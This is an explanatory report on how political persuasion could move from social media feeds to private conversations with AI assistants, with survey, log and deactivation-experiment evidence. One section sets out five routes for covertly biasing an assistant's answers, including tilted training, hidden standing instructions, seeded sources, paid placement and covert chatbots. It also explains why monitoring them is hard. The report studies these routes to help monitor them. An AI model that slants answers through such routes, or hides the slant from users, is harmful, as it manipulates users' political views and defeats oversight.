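# Political influence after social media: persuasion through one-to-one AI assistants, and how it could be monitored

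## What changes when persuasion moves from public feeds to private conversations

An influence operation is a coordinated effort to shift people's opinions or behaviour while hiding who is behind it or what they want. For about two decades, such operations worked mainly through social media, where operators posted under false names and hoped other people would share the posts. People now also have one-to-one conversations with AI assistants, which are general-purpose conversational systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some also have them with companion apps, which are designed for friendship, romance or role-play rather than for tasks. Usually only the user and the provider, the company that runs the product, have a record of these conversations.

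Definitions of an influence operation differ in whom they cover. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI models will help produce propaganda, counts only activity by one state aimed at another state's public. That suits a study of foreign campaigns, but a wider definition is more useful for AI assistants, because a domestic party, a wealthy owner or the provider itself could also have reasons to influence what an assistant tells its users.

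### How an operation works on a feed

The operators open accounts, some in the name of an organisation and some posing as ordinary people, and use them to write posts and replies. They then need amplification, in which other accounts, fake or real, repeat the posts until they appear to people who never chose to follow the source. Reach is the number of people who could have seen the posts.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a campaign that had all of these parts. The operators, very likely in Russia, promoted the "International Burke Institute", a supposed community of experts with an address in Israel. The institute had its own index of national sovereignty, which made Russia look good. The operators used ChatGPT to write posts for X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram, and replies asking real Substack users to follow the institute.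 The typical post got few views, though the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

In this case, OpenAI could read the prompts, in which the operators told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clue that they were Russian. The views and follower counts were public, and the institute's website was still live when the Council on Foreign Relations published *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*.

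Ben Nimmo's *The Breakout Scale*, published by Brookings in 2020, gives researchers a common way to measure how far influence operations spread. A Category One operation stays in one community on one platform. Category Two covers either one community across several platforms or several communities on one platform, and Category Three covers several of both. In Category Four, mainstream media pick up the material. In Category Five, celebrities or politicians repeat it. In Category Six, it triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence. OpenAI put the Burke Institute at the low end of Category Three. The scale relies on data that other people can observe and check as soon as a post goes up.

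When political messages are posted publicly, researchers can also measure who was exposed to them and test whether exposure is related to changes in people's views. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users repeatedly during the 2016 election and collected the posts in their feeds. They counted how many posts in each person's feed came from the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that ran fake American accounts. One percent of the respondents accounted for 70% of the exposures. Most of the Russian posts arrived through retweets by ordinary accounts that the respondents followed. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent had about 4 Russian posts a day in their feed, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.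 Strong Republicans, most of whom needed no persuading to vote for Donald Trump, were the most exposed. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarization or voting.

This design could have missed a small effect, because a post in a feed may go unread and nobody assigned the exposure at random. Outsiders also needed Twitter's help to identify the Russian accounts, and the company later added to its list. Even so, a university team could test a widespread fear by measuring exposure to the posts and looking for an effect. This was possible because many people see the same post, so once researchers have identified it, they can trace it across feeds.

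### What a conversation changes

A private conversation with an AI assistant leaves no public post to trace. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) compares feeds and assistants step by step. Both observe users, make inferences about them, adapt what they present and then observe the reaction. A feed tracks clicks, follows and viewing time, and it mainly selects and orders posts that other people have written. An assistant can use what users say they believe or worry about, ask for more, and write a new reply in response. If a user says that a higher minimum wage would lead to job losses, the next reply can address that concern.

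The assistant's memory may carry such details from one session to the next. The same assistant may help with work, shopping and a family quarrel, so something the user mentioned in one setting may shape its advice in another. Li and colleagues offer all this as a hypothesis about what the design makes possible, and they do not claim that conversations have larger effects than feeds.

Users also help shape their conversations with an AI, which makes its effects harder to measure than those of a leaflet, which is the same for everyone who gets it. In *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, Fresh and Shin (2026) work out what this means for experiments. Suppose researchers assign a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll to talk politics with an AI set up to be rude. The AI opens both conversations identically, but the therapist soon steers the exchange towards civility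 while the troll replies with an insult, so the two have quite different conversations. Random assignment still gives the effect of being assigned to the rude AI, but finding the effect of the rudeness each person encountered requires further assumptions, because each person helped to produce it.

For anyone monitoring persuasion, one transcript is poor evidence of what the next user read. The rules that govern how the AI replies, including its prompt and its fine-tuning (extra training that adjusts how a model behaves), stay constant across users. Fresh and Shin call these rules the policy. The policy is therefore probably the nearest equivalent of the 2016 tweet, but outsiders cannot normally see it.

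Li and colleagues note that many people can inspect a public post, while a tailored conversation with an assistant may be visible mainly to the user and the provider. Even a user who reads every word of it may not see the stored profile or the objective behind the advice.

Some users do release their chats. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws on several public collections. In one, users consented to the release of their conversations. Another, ShareChat, consists of links that users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity had made public. None is a random sample, and the study does not use them to estimate how often AI users in general discuss politics. They would also be a poor way to detect manipulation, because a person who has not noticed it has no particular reason to share the chat.

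The Breakout Scale, an older measure of influence operations, is also poorly suited to private conversations. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale works for operations that seek virality but has trouble with those that do not need many people to see posted content. An assistant could give a million people the same slanted answer in private without any post spreading from one community to another.

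### Exposure and acceptance

A private, tailored message can still fail to persuade. Political scientists usually split persuasion into two steps. A person must first receive a message, by encountering it and taking it in, and then accept it rather than dismiss it. John Zaller made this split famous in a 1992 book on public opinion, although Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, credited the idea to studies that were at least a decade old when he wrote the book.

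"Accept" has a modest meaning in this model. According to *Basic processes of "attitude change"* (Zaller, 1992), people answer a survey question from whatever considerations are on their minds at that moment, rather than from finished opinions. Persuasion adds to the stock of considerations they can draw on. Someone who leaves a conversation with two new reasons for a policy has shifted a little, without being converted, if those reasons still affect their answers weeks later.

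Zaller also argued that people who follow politics closely receive more messages and are better at rejecting the ones that clash with their values. Dobrzynska and Blais (2005) tested this in *The RAS Model*, using the 1988 Canadian election, which was fought mainly over a free trade agreement with the United States. The prediction about reception held: 65% of the most politically aware third of voters knew where the parties stood, against 30% of the least aware third. But aware voters were no better than others at bringing their view of the agreement into line with their values. One election dominated by a single issue is weak evidence against a general theory, and the division into two steps does not depend on the claim about resistance.

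The two steps combine as a product:

*average shift = share of people reached × shift among those reached*

Researchers usually measure the shift in opinion in percentage points, on a scale from 0 to 100. If 2 people in 100 each shift by 5 points because of a conversation, the average opinion of all 100 moves by a tenth of a point. This calculation assumes that people who never had the conversation don't change their opinions. The share of people who have the conversation and the size of their shift must also describe the same sort of person. This is easy to get wrong because people in paid studies may be easier to persuade than people who encounter a chatbot in ordinary life.

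Most experiments on AI persuasion measure only how much people's views shift once a message has reached them. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) object in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that this leaves out the work of getting people's attention, on which campaigns spend heavily. A campaign that builds its own chatbot has to find voters willing to talk to it, whereas people use a general-purpose assistant of their own accord. Anyone who can influence that assistant's answers therefore gets exposure almost free, provided its users ask about politics. The assistant might also reach some of the inattentive people whom political messages usually miss, which could matter more than any improvement in how well the messages are worded.

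Outside researchers can measure in a laboratory how much AI assistants shift opinion, but only the provider has a full count of who had which conversation. On Twitter, researchers could measure reach fairly well without the provider's help, though they did not find a shift.

However, a shift in survey answers does not necessarily have political consequences. In his 2012 essay, Zaller discussed political scientist Gabriel Lenz's finding that partisans adopt their leaders' positions when an interviewer asks but give those positions little weight when they vote. The same could be true of opinions people get from AI assistants.

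### Five routes to the user

Someone who wants to influence what people think can reach them through an AI in five main ways, and a different group of people would know about it in each case.

1. It can train or own the model, and so choose the data and feedback that tilt the answers for every user at once. The people who ran the training would know; everyone else would have to infer the tilt from the answers.
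2. It can change the standing instructions, the text that a provider or a business customer places ahead of every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Those with access to that text would know, and users might notice only if the answers changed abruptly.
3. It can practise source seeding, which means publishing material so that AI systems absorb it in training or retrieve it when they answer. The publisher knows and outsiders can find the pages, but the provider may have no idea that its product is repeating them.
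4. It can pay for placement or advertising inside or beside the answers. The sponsor and the provider know from the contract, and the user knows only if the provider labels the material.
5. It can run its own chatbot and contact people with it, perhaps under a false name. The operator knows, the recipient may not learn who is behind the messages, and an outside provider can see the traffic only if the operator rents a model instead of running a downloaded one.

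Some of these routes need no secrecy. A clearly labelled advertisement in an assistant is persuasion, but it is not an influence operation.

Monitoring can rely less on the provider when the provider has a stake in the persuasion. Twitter had not set up the Russian accounts of 2016 and could expose them, though doing so was embarrassing. When the route is training, standing instructions or paid placement, the provider may be the one seeking influence, or may have taken money from whoever is, and in either case its assurances are weak evidence. Source seeding is the only route that has to leave material in public view, but finding a page does not show how many users read its contents in an assistant's answer.

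Testing the model alone is not enough, because system instructions, access to information and objectives can all change what a fixed model does, as Li and colleagues point out. A clean result in one configuration therefore does not carry over to another. Own-brand chatbots may be the hardest to monitor, since an operator that runs an open-source model has no outside provider to catch misuse. In an early forecast of misuse, OpenAI named real-time content generation in chatbots as a possible new tactic and expected propagandists to turn to open-source models if companies kept their best models under control.

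### What the evidence has to answer

How much any of this matters depends on four questions of fact.

- Has use moved? If few people bring political questions to assistants or companion apps, the share reached is small and even a very persuasive system changes little.
- Does it persuade? An answer needs a shift that outlasts the conversation and that also appears among people whom nobody paid to talk.
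- Has anyone exploited it? A capacity to persuade is different from a party that has used one of the five routes on real users.
- Could anyone tell? This one governs how to read the answer about exploitation, because a short list of known cases could mean that few have tried, or that nobody was in a position to see.

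## How many people take political questions to AI assistants

About half of American adults use AI assistants, but fewer than one in ten used them to look up the 2026 midterm elections. Pollsters usually call these assistants chatbots. In a February survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, 49% of adults said they "ever use" a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). In October, a few weeks before the vote, 8% told Pew they were using a chatbot to find information about the elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*).

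### What people report in surveys

Most of that 8% wanted facts. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) found that 76% looked for candidates' positions, 71% checked something they had heard or read, and 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. These figures are based on only 427 people, so each could be off by nearly 6 percentage points. The 40% who wanted suggestions make up about 3% of all adults.

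Other surveys produce quite different numbers, mostly because they ask different questions. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections*, 56% of American adults said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, which leaves about 44% who sometimes do. But the question began "When using AI chatbots to inform yourself about politics" and asked for reasons, so respondents had to pick "never" to say they didn't use chatbots this way. Someone who had once checked a rumour could reasonably choose fact-checking and be counted in the 44%. The polling firm Change Research asked registered voters which sources they were likely to use to learn about candidates. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports that 15% planned to seek political information from chatbots, but some of them may not follow through.

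Pew Research Center's questions about news show how much the answer options matter. *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* offered a scale, and 2% said they got news from chatbots often, 7% sometimes and 16% rarely, or 25% in all. When Gottfried and colleagues later asked a yes-or-no question, only 13% of adults said they used chatbots to get news. News use is unlikely to have halved while use of the assistants was growing, so people who rarely get news from chatbots probably answered no.

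The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI, surveyed eligible voters in the four days after the July 2024 general election (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*). When respondents named their sources of political information over the previous four weeks, 9% included AI chatbots. But 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of all eligible voters, said they had used one before the election to research current affairs and political issues. The Institute describes this as seeking information relevant to an electoral choice. Current affairs is a broader category, so 13% probably overstates how many people used a chatbot to help them decide how to vote.

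The best source for trends across countries is the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, a survey of almost 100,000 people. Its chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news and what it means* found that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year, though only 1% called AI their main source of news. The growth came largely from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from Southern and Eastern Europe. Press Gazette notes that use for news was not rising in the UK or the US. But AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* found that American use of chatbots for news rose from 6% in 2024 to 11% in 2026. Both could be right if most of the American rise came before 2025.

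| Survey | Date and place | Sample | What it asked about | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Green | October 2026, US | 5,273 adults | Using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections | 8% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | February 2026, US | 5,119 adults | Ever using chatbots to get news | 13% |
| Reuters Institute | Published June 2026, 48 markets | Almost 100,000 people | Using chatbots for news in the past week | 10% |
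| *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* | May 2026, US | 1,892 registered voters | Planning to seek political information from chatbots | 15% |
| Verasight | March 2026, US | 1,000 adults | Reasons for using chatbots to inform yourself about politics | About 44% gave one |
| Luettgau and colleagues | July 2024, UK | 2,499 eligible voters | Using chatbots before the election to research current affairs and politics | 13% |

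Pew's October question is the narrowest and the closest to an election, so 8% is the best current estimate of the share of Americans who knowingly asked an assistant election questions. This figure leaves out people who asked about a tax, a war or a court ruling with no election in mind.

### What the conversations themselves show

Providers can check what people type instead of asking them to remember it. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified by topic a representative sample of about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. According to a Harvard summary, software did the sorting and nobody on the research team saw a user's message. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. The share of messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70%.

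Politics was not one of the study's categories. A question about a candidate's tax plan would probably count as seeking information, and a request for help with a letter to a senator as writing. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) extends the series to September 2026 with similarly broad topics. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes people asking ChatGPT how to register and where to vote, but doesn't give a number. This is a large gap, because OpenAI says more than 1 billion people use ChatGPT.

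Anthropic, which makes Claude, publishes usage data in finer categories. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis from the newsletter Free Systems, used that data for April and May 2026. Politics made up about half a percent of American conversations with Claude, about the same share as home furnishing, and ranked 66th out of 189 topics. Nearly half of the political conversations produced an explanation, more than a fifth produced an analysis or summary, and only 3% ended in advice or a recommendation.

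Elections seem to raise the share of conversations that are about politics. In eight states that held primaries in May, politics rose from about 0.4% of conversations in April to 0.5% in May, while it barely changed in 22 states that voted later. Free Systems estimates that a primary raises the share by about 20%. Eight states is a small sample, but only two of the 210 topics the analysts compared rose more.

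Collections of conversations that outsiders can read give higher shares. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* found political content in 3.3% of conversations in WildChat, a collection that users had agreed to release, and in 18.7% of conversations that people had made public through share links. The study counted anything that touched on public power, including benefit forms and legal documents. Elections and voting were the topic of 4.8% of the political conversations in WildChat, or roughly one in 600 of all WildChat conversations. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, report results from Jonathan Nagler of New York University, who found that politics made up between 5% and 18% of queries in data from WildChat and Grok. Even the low end of that range is above 3.3%, so the share depends on how politics is defined and whether conversations or queries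 are counted. Nagler also found that people asked for facts much more often than for judgments such as whom to vote for.

### Why surveys and logs disagree

Much of the gap between 8% of adults and half a percent of conversations arises because surveys count people, while logs count conversations. Suppose 100 people each have 50 conversations with an assistant during a campaign, and 15 of those people ask about the election in two conversations each. A survey would find that 15% of users had asked about the election, which is Pew's figure for chatbot users. The log would show 30 political conversations out of 5,000, or 0.6%.

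The two methods also classify purposes differently. Pew's respondents could report wanting help choosing a candidate even if they had asked for it once among many other requests, while the Claude data record the main output of each conversation. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes how Adam Johnson, a 40-year-old in West Virginia, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT to work out which candidates matched his values. ChatGPT told him that it shouldn't tell him how to vote, but offered to compare the candidates by criteria he chose. Researchers working from logs might well classify that conversation as analysis, although Johnson was using it to decide his vote.

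Survey respondents also misremember their behavior and tend to give answers that make them look good, the Reuters Institute warns, so they may overreport checking facts. Logs avoid both problems, but each covers one company's customers. Only 6% of American adults told Pew they used Claude, compared with 44% for ChatGPT, and the most common topics in Claude conversations are business and schoolwork.

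Even a small share of conversations can amount to many political messages. ChatGPT users were sending about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, according to OpenAI figures quoted in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*. If Claude's half a percent applied to them, that would be 90 million political messages a week. Politics also came up more often in longer conversations in WildChat, appearing in 2.6% of those with a single user message and 12.4% of those with eleven or more. Politics has been a small part of social media too. Meta reported that it made up about 6% of what Americans saw in their Facebook feeds in 2020, and later less than 3%.

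### Replacing social media, search or other people

There is little sign so far that assistants are drawing people away from social media for news. The Reuters Institute found that 54% of respondents got news from social media and video networks in 2026, more than from television or from news organisations' own sites. The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026) reports that including people who get news from AI chatbots raises the total only to 56%. Since 10% use chatbots for news, about four in five of them must also get news from social media. Use of WhatsApp, YouTube, TikTok and Instagram for news was also growing.

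These are counts of users, though, so they would not show a change if someone still opened Instagram every day but spent half as long on it as before. Detecting this would require records of how many minutes the same people spend on each service over time.

Assistants are more likely to replace search engines. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, interprets the Reuters data as showing that some people have begun to use chatbots instead of search engines for news. But Americans are still far more likely to turn first to a search engine than a chatbot for breaking news. In a Pew poll covered in Mediaite's *Overhyped?*, 28% said they would turn first to a search engine, 19% to social media and 1% to a chatbot.

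Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of American adults read the AI summaries that appear above search results, a larger share than uses chatbots. Someone who looks up a ballot measure may get an AI-written answer without choosing to consult an AI, and may not mention it in a survey about chatbots. The company that runs the search engine controls the wording of these summaries much as a chatbot's developer controls its answers, although a summary isn't a conversation.

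The evidence on whether chatbots replace conversation with other people is mostly anecdotal. Johnson, for example, went through his ballot with ChatGPT rather than with a friend or relative. Other voters told NPR that they used chatbots for minor races with little news coverage, where they might otherwise have voted without knowing much. In the Reuters survey, the most common use of chatbots for news was asking follow-up questions, which 42% of users reported. A social media feed can't answer those questions, so some of this use is probably new rather than replacing something else.

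Some assistants are built into social media, including Meta AI in WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, and Grok in X. In Pew's February survey, 14% of adults said they used Meta AI and 8% Grok, but the question did not cover where they used them. A person who asks Meta AI about a news story inside WhatsApp could reasonably report using social media, a chatbot or both. When an X user tags Grok in a post, the answer is public and researchers can collect it.

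Companion apps have far fewer adult users. Only 4% of American adults told Pew they used chatbots for companionship, and 3% said they used Character.ai, the one companion app Pew asked about by name.

### Who asks, and whether it affects them

People who follow the news closely are more likely to get news from chatbots. The Reuters Institute found that 18% of the heaviest news consumers used chatbots for news, compared with 7% of people who get news once a day. Use was also higher among people who placed themselves very far to the left (16%) or right (15%). This weakens the suggestion by Chen and colleagues that assistants might reach people whom political messages usually miss. The suggestion could still be right, because someone who ignores the news all year and asks a chatbot one question the night before voting would not be counted as using it for news.

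Age is the other clear divide. Among Americans under 50, 11% used chatbots for election information, compared with 4% of older adults. The overall share could therefore rise as today's users get older, if they keep using chatbots this way.

If the 8% who asked about the elections all moved 5 points in the same direction, average opinion would shift by 0.4 points. But they use different assistants and ask different questions, so some of the movement would probably cancel out, unless someone had biased the answers toward one side.

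People who use an assistant for politics are not necessarily persuaded by it. In the UK survey, about half of those who had used chatbots for political information thought the chatbots had influenced their perspective, and 40% felt some influence on their voting intentions. Most of that 40% said it had encouraged them to vote. But people are poor judges of what changed their minds. A voter who asks about a party's tax plan may already have been moving towards that party, while another may pick up a slant without noticing and report no influence. Researchers have to decide at random who uses what to separate the assistant's effect from people's reasons for using it.

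## What happened when people were paid to leave social media

People paid to stay off Facebook for several weeks ended up knowing less about the news, but in most experiments their political attitudes barely changed. In these studies, called deactivation experiments, researchers randomly choose whom to pay to stop using a service, then compare those people with others who keep using it. Because the choice is random, the two groups should otherwise be alike.

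### How a deactivation experiment works

The largest of these experiments took place before the 2020 US presidential election. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues ran the same experiment on Facebook and Instagram, in partnership with Meta, which owns both (*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, 2024).

Meta put invitations in users' feeds, and people who clicked were asked whether they would give up the platform for one week for $25, and for six weeks for $150. Of the 10.6 million Facebook users invited, 673,388 clicked and 52,821 agreed to take part and to leave if asked. After the researchers removed light users and people who didn't finish the first survey, 19,857 remained, fewer than 2 in every 1,000 invited. The Instagram experiment had 15,585 participants.

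The researchers then randomly assigned 27% of participants to leave for six weeks and the other 73%, the control group, to leave for one week. The control group was larger because its members cost less. Because both groups left, everyone had agreed to the same kind of request and had the same experience at the start. This gave members of the control group less reason to drop out and made it hard for either group to guess which answers the researchers were hoping for. The drawback is that the experiment measures only the effect of the five extra weeks.

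Meta switched off the accounts, but participants could log back in at any time if they gave up the payment. According to the company's records, after the control group's week off ended, about 90% of its members used the platform on a given day, compared with 15% to 20% of those assigned to stay away. After the election, both groups answered questions about the news, the parties, the candidates and their own vote. The researchers also checked state voting records and campaign donations, and some participants let them track which apps they used.

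Some of the people assigned to leave don't, so a plain comparison of the two groups understates the effect of leaving. Researchers correct for this with a division:

*effect of leaving = difference between the groups ÷ difference in the share who left*

Suppose there are 1,000 people in each group, and those assigned to leave end up an average of 2 points lower on a 100-point scale of hostility to the other party. Of those assigned to leave, 850 stay away, but so do 50 people in the control group, so the assignment keeps an extra 800 people off the platform. The whole 2-point difference has to come from those 800 people, who are 80% of the group, so the average effect of leaving on them is 2 ÷ 0.8, or 2.5 points.

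The 2-point figure is the effect of assignment, and the 2.5-point figure is the effect on compliers, the people who leave if paid and stay if not. The division is valid only if assignment affects people's answers solely by getting them off the platform. If the $150 itself made people more generous towards their opponents, that change would be wrongly counted as an effect of leaving Facebook. Allcott and colleagues applied the same principle, but measured compliance by the share of days on which people used the platform instead of sorting them into leavers and stayers. The payment cut daily use by about 83%, so the correction made their estimates roughly a fifth larger.

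### Facebook and Instagram before American elections

Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and two other economists had already run a smaller experiment, published as *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), before the 2018 midterm elections. They paid a random subset of 2,897 Facebook users to stay off the site for four weeks. Those who left knew less about the news and were less polarized than those who stayed.

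Researchers mainly measure two kinds of polarization. Affective polarization is how much more warmly people feel towards their own political side than towards the other. Issue polarization is how far apart the two sides are on policy. Effects on either are usually given in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers are spread. In 2018, leaving Facebook reduced issue polarization by 0.10 SD, enough to move someone from being more polarized than 50% of people to being more polarized than about 46%. Affective polarization fell by 0.06 SD, which was too small for a study of that size to distinguish from chance.

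The much larger 2020 experiment did not find the same fall in issue polarization. On both platforms, Allcott and colleagues ruled out a change of more than 0.04 SD in either direction. Affective polarization fell by 0.03 SD on each platform, which was not statistically significant after adjusting for the number of outcomes tested. For comparison, affective polarization in the United States has risen by about 0.02 SD a year since 1978.

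Leaving Facebook did reduce people's knowledge of recent news. The drop was about 0.10 SD, less than a fifth of the gap between people with and without a college degree. Those who left were less likely to know, for example, that undercover agents had foiled a militia's plot to kidnap the governor of Michigan. But they were also less likely to believe some false stories, including one that millions of people had cast fraudulent ballots. Their overall improvement in telling true stories from false ones was not significant after the same correction, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the loss of news knowledge.

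People who left also took part in politics less, mainly because they posted less about it and signed fewer petitions online. Some of this drop is automatic, since people can't post on Facebook while they are off it. Turnout did not change by more than about 1.6 percentage points.

The effect on vote choice may matter most for political influence, because polarization measures the distance between two sides, which might not change if a platform pushed everyone towards the same candidate. Leaving Facebook reduced Donald Trump's share of the two-party vote among participants by an estimated 1.16 percentage points. An effect of that size could decide a close election, but the estimate narrowly missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. They also note that participants' views of Trump hardly changed, and that such a small change would normally come with a much smaller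 shift in votes. The estimate could reflect a real effect or chance, and nobody has run a larger experiment that could settle the question.

### France and Bosnia

An experiment during the 2022 French presidential election had similar results to the 2020 American one. Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues (2024, *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*) offered French voters €80 to leave Facebook for about three weeks. Of the 2,246 who agreed to enter a lottery for a place, 1,117 won. Those who left were happier and knew less about the news, but were no less polarized overall. About half of them also received four messages of advice on topics such as checking information and staying civil online, but the advice did little to make them better informed.

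It is less clear how many of them actually left. The polling firm Ipsos checked whether accounts were switched off and sent reminders, but kept no record of how many people needed one. In a survey between the two rounds of the election, only 35% to 38% of those assigned to leave said they hadn't looked at Facebook at all, though more than 70% said they checked it at most once a day. Arceneaux and colleagues suspect that some people thought the question was about their normal habits. They report only the effect of being assigned to leave. If the survey answers were accurate, the effect of leaving completely could be up to about 2.9 times as large.

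The French study was also too small to reliably detect an effect the size of the American one. It had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.14 SD, but the American estimate for affective polarization was 0.03 SD. The French null result is therefore consistent with either a small reduction in affective polarization or none.

Bosnia and Herzegovina is the exception. Nejla Ašimović and colleagues ran an experiment there in July 2019, in the week around the commemoration of the Srebrenica genocide, in which the Bosnian Serb Army killed 8,372 Bosnian Muslim men and boys. People who left Facebook that week came to view other ethnic groups less favourably. The effect was concentrated in places where most people belonged to the same ethnic group, according to *How Do Social Media Influence Ethnic Polarization?*, a summary by CSMaP, the New York University centre behind the study.

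Arceneaux and colleagues report a possible explanation from the Bosnian team. People who stayed on Facebook may have seen members of other groups express sorrow about the killings. Those who left may have talked only to people from their own group, who shared memories of what the other groups had done. If so, Facebook had this effect because the conversations people had without it that week were worse.

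About 350 users, the number given in Tech Policy Press' *New research on Facebook use in Bosnia and Herzegovina*, is a small sample for this conclusion. Two years later, Ašimović, Nagler and Tucker (2023), in *Replicating the effects of Facebook deactivation in an ethnically polarized setting*, repeated the experiment in Cyprus, another ethnically divided society. They did not reproduce the main effect and could not rule out that leaving Facebook had no effect. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists the outcome as mixed in its entry *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting*.

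### WhatsApp as a private channel

WhatsApp resembles an AI assistant more than Facebook does, because outsiders can't see what people read there. Messages are encrypted, and there is no feed. Material spreads when people forward it to a friend or a group, often as a video, image or voice recording with nothing to show who made it. In Brazil, where 48% of people used WhatsApp for news in 2021, it is where people report seeing the most misinformation.

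Before Brazil's 2022 presidential election, Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds*, paid WhatsApp users to turn off automatic downloads of videos, images and audio, and not to click on any that arrived. Participants still received text messages. One group did this for three weeks and the control group for three days. The researchers did not pay people to leave WhatsApp entirely because Brazilians use it to talk to their families, run businesses and pay bills, so anyone willing to give it up for weeks would be unusual.

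*Misinformation Exposure Beyond Traditional Feeds* (Ventura, 2024) reports that researchers enrolled 773 people through Facebook advertisements. The researchers couldn't read participants' messages, so they asked for weekly screenshots of the phone screen that shows how much data WhatsApp has stored. Watching videos would increase that total.

A few days after the vote, participants went through a list of stories and said whether they had come across each one and whether they believed it. The false stories were rumours that fact-checkers had identified during the campaign, and the true ones came from mainstream news. One false story cited in *WhatsApp increases users’ exposure to false rumors* (Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues, 2023) was that a ballot would be annulled if the voter chose a president and left the other races blank. One true story was that the price of oil in Brazil had fallen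 below the world average.

People who had gone without media recalled fewer of the false rumours, by 0.38 SD. This is a large effect for an experiment of this kind, and it suggests that forwarded media was a major source of rumours. They also recalled fewer of the true stories, but that drop was considerably smaller. Recall is an imperfect measure, though, because participants knew they had been avoiding media. Some may have assumed they couldn't have seen a story and so said they hadn't.

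But the people who left were no better at judging which stories were true, and no less polarized. Of the two steps of persuasion, exposure fell sharply while acceptance stayed about the same. This may be partly because people judge a rumour mostly by whether it suits their side, so someone who first hears it in a survey reacts much like someone who has already seen it five times.

The average also combined two opposite changes. People who had been receiving political material several times a day got better at spotting false rumours once it stopped, while people who had rarely received any got worse. Ventura and colleagues note that earlier studies had found something similar, but they had not planned this comparison in advance, so the result is tentative and needs further testing.

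The null result on polarization is weak evidence of no effect. An experiment with 773 people in two groups of similar size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of roughly 0.2 standard deviations, which is more than six times the change in affective polarization that Allcott and colleagues estimated for Facebook. Ventura acknowledges that the study had too few participants to detect small effects.

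Partly for that reason, the team ran a larger version in 2024, before national elections in India and South Africa and local elections in Brazil. *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections*, by Majumdar, Ventura and three colleagues, describes two ways of cutting back over four weeks. Some people avoided media, as before, and others limited WhatsApp to 10 minutes a day. The control groups did the same for only three days. Everyone could earn $15 for completing surveys and uploading screenshots, and the four-week groups could earn another $45 for cutting back.

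*Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections* (Ventura, 2025, slides) enrolled 2,426 people, of whom 2,220 finished: 653 in India, 742 in South Africa and 825 in Brazil. They judged eight headlines, four true and four false, and reported how they felt about the main parties, party leaders, and ethnic or religious groups in their country.

The results were much the same as in 2022. People who cut back saw less misinformation and less abusive political talk, but also less real news. They judged the headlines no more accurately, and their political attitudes did not shift. They felt happier, which the smaller Brazilian study had not found. University of Maryland's *GEIS Affiliates Awarded Best Paper in Political Behavior at MPSA* reports that they also spent more time on hobbies and with other people. Early results from India had suggested a change in prejudice between identity groups, but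 the later summary of all three countries doesn't mention one.

With 2,220 people, the experiment could probably detect an effect of about 0.12 standard deviations if the researchers combine everyone who cut back for four weeks. So cutting out most WhatsApp use for a month probably doesn't change political attitudes by much more than that, at least among people willing to try it. The experiment would still miss an effect as small as Facebook's.

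Researchers could ask about these specific rumours in a survey because many people had received the same ones. If an AI assistant gave each user a slightly different misleading answer, researchers might have no common story to ask about.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | People randomised | What they gave up | Knowledge | Polarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, US 2018 | 2,897 | Facebook, 4 weeks | Less news knowledge | Issue polarization fell 0.10 SD |
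| Allcott and colleagues, US 2020 | 19,857 | Facebook, 6 weeks | Less news knowledge | No significant change |
| Allcott and colleagues, US 2020 | 15,585 | Instagram, 6 weeks | No significant change overall | No significant change |
| Arceneaux and colleagues, France 2022 | 2,246 | Facebook, about 3 weeks | Less news knowledge | No overall change |
| CSMaP, Bosnia 2019 | 556 | Facebook, about 1 week | Less news knowledge | Views of other ethnic groups worsened |
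| Ventura and colleagues, Brazil 2022 | 773 | WhatsApp media, 3 weeks | Recalled fewer rumours, and somewhat less real news | No change |
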